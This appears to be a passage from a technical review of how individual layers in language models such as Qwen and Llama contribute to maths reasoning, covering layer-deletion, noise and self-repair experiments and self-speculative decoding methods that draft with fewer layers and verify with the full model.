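The effect of deleting layers also depends on how many are removed at once. Song and colleagues found that HellaSwag performance depended mostly on the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Gromov and colleagues found that it fell as soon as they removed deep layers from Llama 2 70B. The models differ, but Gromov and colleagues also removed whole blocks of layers, which leaves fewer layers to compensate for the missing ones.

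### The layers that maths depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, disabled the layers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B one at a time by setting each layer's weights to zero. They tested the base version of each model, an instruction-tuned version, one trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning.

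Accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems, collapsed when the same layers were disabled in all four versions. These critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were only 10–30%. The earliest layers were a separate case, because without them the models could not write coherent text.

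These losses are too large for layers that only check answers, so the critical layers must help produce the solutions. They are about 82% of the way through Qwen but close to the middle of Llama.

The reasoning models had learned to write long solutions, but their maths did not depend on a new layer. This agrees with the CountDown experiments, in which reinforcement learning appeared to strengthen a checking mechanism that the base model already had. Song and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that later training spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. But in their comparison, the DeepSeek-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly more robust than the original in the deeper layers, and both were vulnerable in the early and middle ones.

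The table compares the layers that mattered most in the single-layer tests.

| Model | Task | Scoring | Most harmful layers to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Likelihood | The earliest |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Generation | Also middle and deep layers |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | Generation | 6, 23 and 35 of 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HellaSwag | Likelihood | The earliest |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Generation | 15 and 18 of 32 |
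| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Generation | 23 of 28 |

To explore why certain layers are critical for maths, Nepal and colleagues sorted the token vectors at every layer into clusters and compared these with the clusters at layer 0:

NMI = I(C(0), C(l)) / ((H(C(0)) + H(C(l))) / 2)

Here C(l) is the grouping at layer l, I is the information that two groupings share, and H is the entropy of one grouping. NMI is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On maths text, NMI fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, close to the critical layers. It hardly changed on trivia. The paper suggests that the critical layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, but it used only one long prompt per task and calls the analysis exploratory.

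### Early importance and late activity

A layer can be very active without being important for the answer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, compared the two in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average length of the residual stream's vectors stayed low up to layer 18 and grew rapidly after that. They then added random noise to the stream at one layer at a time and measured the lost share of accuracy:

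importance = (normal accuracy − accuracy with noise) / normal accuracy

Layers 6 to 9 and layer 13 scored highest, with 0.34 for layer 6. Sahoo and colleagues propose that these layers do the critical reasoning and that layers 20 to 28 amplify and refine it. The generate-then-check claim also gives earlier and later layers different roles, but amplifying an answer doesn't involve checking it.

The evidence for the division is weak because the noise test used only 50 problems. If the model normally solved about 61% of them, as it did in the main test, a score of 0.34 means about ten fewer correct answers. Noise also appeared to improve accuracy at four layers, with scores down to almost −0.25, or about seven more correct answers. Differences of this size may largely be due to chance.

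The test also doesn't isolate what a layer does. The noise disturbs everything in the stream at that depth, including what earlier layers wrote, and every later layer then processes the disturbed vector. Noise at layer 6 passes through many more layers than noise at layer 25, so it has more chances to cause errors. The late growth in activity is also ambiguous, because a long vector may contain large components unrelated to the answer.

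### Running layers twice

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, September 2026) tested every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B by either removing the block or running it twice. It measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question.

Accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed or repeated blocks that included layers from both before and after layer 6. Song and colleagues had also found layer 6 to be critical in this model. Removing layers after layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy above the normal model's without retraining.

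The two boundaries matched changes in the predictions the researchers decoded from each layer. The researchers call this match correlational, and it comes from one model and one exam. They generally scored MMLU-Pro by comparing the logits of the answer letters, and late layers seem least important under this kind of measure. But when Qwen3-8B had to write solutions to GSM8K problems, removing layer 35 lowered its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

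These results are evidence against layers having roles tied to a fixed place in a sequence. Running layers 18 to 22 a second time can improve on their first output, whereas a second run should be useless or harmful if those layers performed one step and produced a finished result. But the boundary at layer 6 shows that layers are not interchangeable either. The copied centre layer did so much damage in Llama 2 because it replaced the other middle layers, whereas Westerhoff and colleagues kept every layer and added extra runs.

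They then reproduced *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), which searches for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated layers, called a program, for each question. On maths problems of five difficulty levels, the six models they tested solved 28% on average when run normally. For 72% of the problems, at least one of 100 fixed programs gave the right answer. Someone has to know the right answer to tell which program worked, so this doesn't amount to a model with 72% accuracy.

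The successful programs also don't reveal stable roles for layers. When a program with several edits corrected a wrong answer, undoing one edit broke the correction in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. Programs corrected wrong answers about 1.5 times as often when those answers were close to the right one as when they were unrelated to it. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that most programs adjust an answer the model has nearly reached rather than add new reasoning.

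The original method also trains a small network to choose a program for each question. In the reproduction, this network improved accuracy only where the original prompt had led the model to format its answers badly. With a better prompt, its first choice was always the normal order of layers.

### What a deletion changes

When an experimenter deletes layer l−1, layer l receives a vector that it never received in training. Let f(l, h) be what layer l adds when its input is h. The stream after layer l then changes from

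h(l+1) = h(l−1) + f(l−1, h(l−1)) + f(l, h(l))

to

h′(l+1) = h(l−1) + f(l, h(l−1))

Deleting a layer removes its contribution and changes the vector that every later layer receives, which alters their contributions too. A fall in accuracy can therefore reflect the loss of what the deleted layer did or the disruption to later layers.

Gromov and colleagues found signs of such confusion when they removed the deepest layers apart from the last. Accuracy on MMLU fell rapidly without retraining, but after a little retraining it was about as high as when they used angle to choose which block to remove. They take this as strong evidence that retraining repairs the join between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Most single-layer tests don't retrain the model, so they probably overstate how much of the lost ability was in the deleted layer.

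A useful control for deleting a layer is to make a random change of the same size at the same position, unrelated to what the layer computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for blocks in an image model. If the random changes do as much harm as deleting the block, the deletion reveals little about the block's role.

### Later layers that compensate

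Deletion can also make a layer seem less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* describes experiments on a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced one layer's attention output with output from other prompts. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost direct contribution to the right answer's logit. For example, if a layer directly added 2.0 to that logit, removing its contribution would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

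Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of whichever token is leading and lowered it less after the deletion. Their normal behavior is different from checking, which would require them to lower the scores of wrong tokens more than those of right ones.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

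self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Part of this repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution counts for slightly more:

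change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone therefore offsets 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it in their experiments on true and false statements, where opposition already present in later components explained most of the response.

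Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a component to zero, or to its average, removes a different amount of its signal on each prompt. A deletion may remove most of the signal on one question and reverse it on another. So a layer may seem to matter only for certain questions because the deletion was stronger on those questions.

### Losing the output but keeping the answer

A damaged model may still have the right answer but fail to express it. The clearest examples come from pruning individual weights inside the layers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned 60% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on hard maths problems that the intact model had solved. The pruned model solved 20% of them, gave a wrong final answer to 8%, and never finished its reasoning on the other 72%. When it did finish, it was right 72% of the time.

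The result for layer 35 of Qwen3-8B is ambiguous in the same way. Song and colleagues found that removing any one of certain attention heads in that layer lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points, and they call these "reasoning heads". But layer 35 is the model's last layer, so the heads may be needed to write the next word correctly rather than to work out the solution. Loss of fluency is a less likely explanation for the result at layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B, because Nepal and colleagues found that the model still wrote largely fluent text without that layer.

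Changes that improve accuracy can mislead in the same way. In Qwen3-32B, one fixed program of skipped and repeated layers clearly raised maths scores. Westerhoff and colleagues explain that scores rose because the model answered within a 50-token limit, not because it reasoned better.

### A test in both directions

A double dissociation, in which one intervention harms answering but not checking and another does the reverse, would be stronger evidence for specialised layers. The table illustrates such a result with invented figures.

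| Intervention | Answers correctly | Judges a given answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Disable some middle layers | 45% | 78% |
| Disable some late layers | 78% | 55% |

Damaging the late layers impairs checking but not answering. This rules out an explanation that the middle-layer result alone leaves open, that answering is more fragile and any damage to the model would affect it first.

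The two tasks should use the same questions and require equally short outputs, so that a loss of fluency affects both equally. Half of the answers to be judged should be correct, because a damaged model that rejects everything would otherwise seem good at finding errors. Even a clear result would apply only to answers already in the text, not to ones the model has yet to write.

Double dissociations can fail to appear even in a small network. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) tests whether a network trained to repeat words uses separate routes for real and invented words. The researchers disabled the network's units one at a time and found only a single dissociation. Disabling one unit caused errors on up to 80% of both kinds of word.

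No study of language models discussed here has met the test for answering and checking. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found something like the first half of that test. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and used questions that the intact model got right both in free answers and as multiple choice. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could no longer give the answer freely but still chose the right option. In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth. But choosing among options differs from checking an answer, and Wen and colleagues found no opposite intervention that harmed the choice and spared free answers.

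The CountDown experiments come closer to testing whether later layers verify answers. Switching off three heads made the model reject its correct solutions, but Lee and colleagues did this only when the model was about to give a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can calculate without those heads. Bertolazzi and colleagues located checking and addition in largely different layers, but they intervened to improve checking and did not disable each set of layers to test both abilities. When Deng removed late layers, performance fell mostly on items where the middle layers had favoured the wrong answer, but Deng tested only answering.

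These partial results can't be combined into a double dissociation, because they come from different models and tasks. To show one, an experiment would have to apply both interventions to the same model and measure both abilities under each.

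## Decoding systems that draft with fewer layers and verify with the full model

In self-speculative decoding, a model drafts the next few tokens with some of its layers switched off, then runs in full to verify them. Engineers assigned these drafting and verifying roles to make decoding faster, and the output should be what the full model would have written on its own.

Drafting saves time because a model can score several tokens in one pass in little more time than it takes to score one. In each pass, the processor has to load all the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *Draft & Verify* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2023) reports that generating 128 tokens one at a time with LLaMA 2 13B can take up to 100 times as long as a single pass over 128 tokens. Normally a model can't generate several tokens in one pass, because it needs each token before it can predict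 the next, but a draft supplies those tokens in advance.

### The acceptance rule

In each round, the reduced model drafts K tokens one after another and records the probability q it gave each of them. The full model then reads the text and the whole draft in one pass, which gives its own probability p for every drafted token. The system goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement x from

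r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y)), summed over all tokens y

If the system accepts all K drafted tokens, the same pass also supplies the next token. When a model always writes its most probable token, the system accepts a drafted token only if the full model also gives it the highest probability (*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026).

Suppose the text so far is "The Colosseum is" and the draft continues with "in central Paris". For each drafted token, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the token if the number is below p/q.

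| Drafted token | q (reduced model) | p (full model) | Chance of acceptance | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | Accepted |
| central | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.52 | Accepted |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.64 | Rejected |

Suppose the full model gives Rome 0.7, Italy 0.2 and Paris 0.1 for the third token, while the reduced model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The full model's probability is higher by 0.3 for Rome and by 0.1 for Italy, so the system picks Rome as the replacement with probability 0.75 and Italy with 0.25. If it picks Rome, one pass of the full model has produced three tokens, "in central Rome".

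The replacement rule preserves the full model's probabilities. Rome can appear because the reduced model drafts it (0.4) or because the system rejects Paris and then draws Rome (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). These add up to 0.7, the full model's probability for Rome. *ECHO* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any token by adding the same two routes, where p is the full model's probability and q is the reduced model's: min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p.

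How much time this saves depends on how often the two models agree. If each drafted token passes with the same probability α, a round produces on average

(1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With four drafted tokens and α = 0.9, that is 4.1 tokens. If drafting a token takes half as long as a full pass, the round takes as long as three full passes, so the system is about 1.4 times as fast as normal. With α = 0.6 it produces only 2.3 tokens in the same time and is slower than ordinary decoding. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) warns that careless layer skipping has this effect.

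### Searching for layers to skip

Zhang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and searched for parts that it could skip while drafting. They treated each layer's attention and MLP as separate parts, which gave 80 parts in LLaMA 2 13B. They tried 1,000 combinations, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, and looked for the combination with the shortest average time per accepted token on eight sample texts.

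For news summaries, the best combination skipped 24 attention parts and 12 MLPs, and the full model accepted about 92% of the drafted tokens. The skipped parts were mostly in the second half of the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first half can predict most tokens accurately and that the second half is relatively redundant. This fits the finding that removing deep layers often does little harm to a model's performance.

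Their comparison shows that this redundancy has limits. Decoding ran at 1.57 times its normal speed with the combination of skipped parts they found by searching, but at 0.95 times when they skipped the same number of parts in a single block at the end of the model. Skipping a block in the middle gave 0.89, and skipping one at the start gave 0.70. The reduced model therefore still needs some of its late layers to draft well. The search also rewarded speed, so it favoured skipping parts that take a long time to run, regardless of their function.

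In the main tests, decoding was 1.21 to 1.99 times as fast as normal, with the largest gain in LLaMA 2 70B. Skipping more of the model required training. Skipping 43 of the 80 parts in the 13B model lowered the acceptance rate to 70% and the speedup to 1.15 times. Training the reduced model on 60 million tokens raised the acceptance rate to 90% and the speedup to 1.96 times, but the system then had to store a second set of weights.

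### Training early layers to draft

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, trained the whole model so that its early layers could draft. They began by decoding every layer of a 32-layer Llama model as it completed a Python function. On average, a token needed 23.45 layers, so even a perfect rule for stopping early would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. For one token, "range" was the leading prediction as early as layer 7, lost its lead between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. Decoding only the last ten layers would have made this look like a late correction rather than a return to an earlier prediction.

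The training method randomly skips layers, later ones more often, so that the model relies less on them. It also scores the predictions of intermediate layers, using the model's own output matrix. After this training, Llama 2 7B answered 11.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly from layer 16, up from 0.6%. The full model's accuracy fell slightly, from 58.5% to 56.8%. The middle layer became a much better drafter but still missed most of the answers that the full model could give.

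The model drafts by stopping at a chosen layer, then verifies the draft by continuing from the saved results through the remaining layers, so it doesn't rerun the early ones. This is the closest engineered counterpart to the generate-then-check claim, since later layers do the verifying. Elhoushi and colleagues reported speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times.

These systems chose the drafting layer for speed, and the fastest choice can be well before the layer where drafts are most reliable. In a 24-layer model trained to turn requests into structured commands, the full model accepted 76% of the tokens drafted at layer 6 and almost 99% of those drafted at layer 18. But drafting at layer 6 doubled the decoding speed, while drafting at layer 18 raised it by only 24%.

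### Later systems and new measurements

*AdaDecode* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the original model frozen and trained small output heads for three intermediate layers. If a head gives its top token a high enough probability, the system starts on the next token immediately and runs the remaining layers for both tokens together later. Decoding ran at 1.14 to 1.73 times normal speed with the trained heads, but at only 0.84 times normal speed when the model's own output matrix replaced them. The intermediate layers already contained much of the information for predicting the token, but the system needed trained heads to use it.

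At a confidence threshold of 0.85, the full model rejected about 6% of the early predictions. These disagreements add up over a long text. On a programming test, 99.6% of outputs matched those of ordinary decoding when the system verified its early predictions, but only 65.2% did when it skipped verification. These match rates count only identical text, so they don't show how many of the changed programs were wrong.

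*A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (August 2026) compared SWIFT and ConfLayers, two methods that choose which layers to skip while the model is running. SWIFT drafts with some layers skipped and verifies with the full model. The audit treated ConfLayers as a method that stops early without verification, although *ConfLayers* (2026) describes it as a way to build draft models. Excluding the time spent searching for layers, SWIFT was 5–21% faster than ConfLayers in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. But the audit gives no times for ordinary decoding, so it can't show whether either method saved time overall. In one case, it also reports a longer time for ConfLayers without the search than with it.

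SWIFT's accuracy figures are also puzzling, because its output should follow the full model's distribution exactly. On GSM8K, it solved 30.3% of the problems with the smaller model, compared with 18.0% for ordinary decoding. With the larger model it solved 30.7%, compared with 41.3%. Rounding errors are unlikely to cause differences this large, which suggests that the implementation or the test conditions differed.

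ECHO, from September 2026, is faster and uses each group of layers for more than one job. It builds a tree of possible continuations from earlier phrases and from predictions at an early layer. The early layers test these candidates several times and collect the ones that pass. The later layers then process the collected tokens in one pass, and the system accepts or replaces them by the usual rule. Average speedups ranged from 2.4x to 2.9x in five models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

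Ma and colleagues mostly used models that had already received LayerSkip training. On Llama 3.1 8B, ECHO was 2.71 times as fast as ordinary decoding with that training and 2.44 times as fast without it, so the training helps but isn't necessary for a speedup.

Later studies measured smaller gains for the two original methods than their developers had reported:

| Method | Originally reported speedup | Speedup in later tests |
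|---|---|---|
| Draft & Verify | 1.21–1.99 | 1.03–1.14 (Wei and colleagues); 1.26 (Ma and colleagues) |
| LayerSkip | 1.34–2.16 | 1.22–1.63 (Ma and colleagues) |

The original speedups are a poor guide to what these methods achieve elsewhere. The lower figures in later studies don't refute them, though, because the models, tasks and hardware differed and each later study was promoting a rival method.

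### Agreement with the full model

In all these systems, "verification" means agreement with the full model, so a mistake that the draft and the full model share will pass. The system can also reject a true answer. Suppose the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the site of the Colosseum and "Rome" only 0.2. If a draft proposes "Rome" with probability 0.8, the system rejects it three times out of four.

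The full model is usually more accurate than its reduced version, so verification often removes errors. Elhoushi and colleagues show samples of text from intermediate layers with the mistakes marked, and they write that verification with the remaining layers fixes them. Verification can fix a mistake only where the full model would have written something correct.

The comparison also takes place outside the network. The layers produce probabilities, and ordinary code compares p with q. In the worked example, the full model computes its probability for "Paris" at the token "central", where attention can't read later tokens, so no layer has read the drafted word "Paris" when computing that probability. In the CountDown experiments, by contrast, attention heads read a written result and compared it with the target.

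In LayerSkip, the later layers start from the vector that produced the draft. But they start from the same vector in ordinary decoding, which has no draft, and perform the same calculation on it. The original question is whether that calculation includes a check of the leading candidate, and the acceptance rate doesn't settle it. A high rate means that later layers seldom change the prediction, which could happen because they check it and find it correct or because they don't check it at all.

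### Different divisions of the same model

If training had produced separate drafting and verifying layers, where engineers divide the model should matter a great deal. Ma and colleagues varied the dividing point in a 16-layer Llama model. ECHO's speedup was between 2.64 and 2.72 when the early group ended at layer 4, 6, 8 or 12, and fell to 1.76 only when it ended at layer 2. Speed is an indirect measure, because a later division improves the drafts but requires more computation to produce them. Still, there is no sign of a natural boundary in these results. Ma and colleagues write that both groups of layers can draft and verify.

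The last layers, which would be the verifiers under the generate-then-check claim, can also produce the drafts. In *SEED*, Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to draft with only their last two layers, which can attend to the results that the full model has stored for earlier text. The full model then verifies the draft. The average speedup was 2.6 times for the smaller model and 2.7 times for the larger one, and accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

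Looped models pass text through the same block of layers several times. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes how such a model can draft after a few passes and verify after the remaining ones. Both steps use the same layers and weights, and only the decoding schedule determines which passes count as drafting and which as verification.
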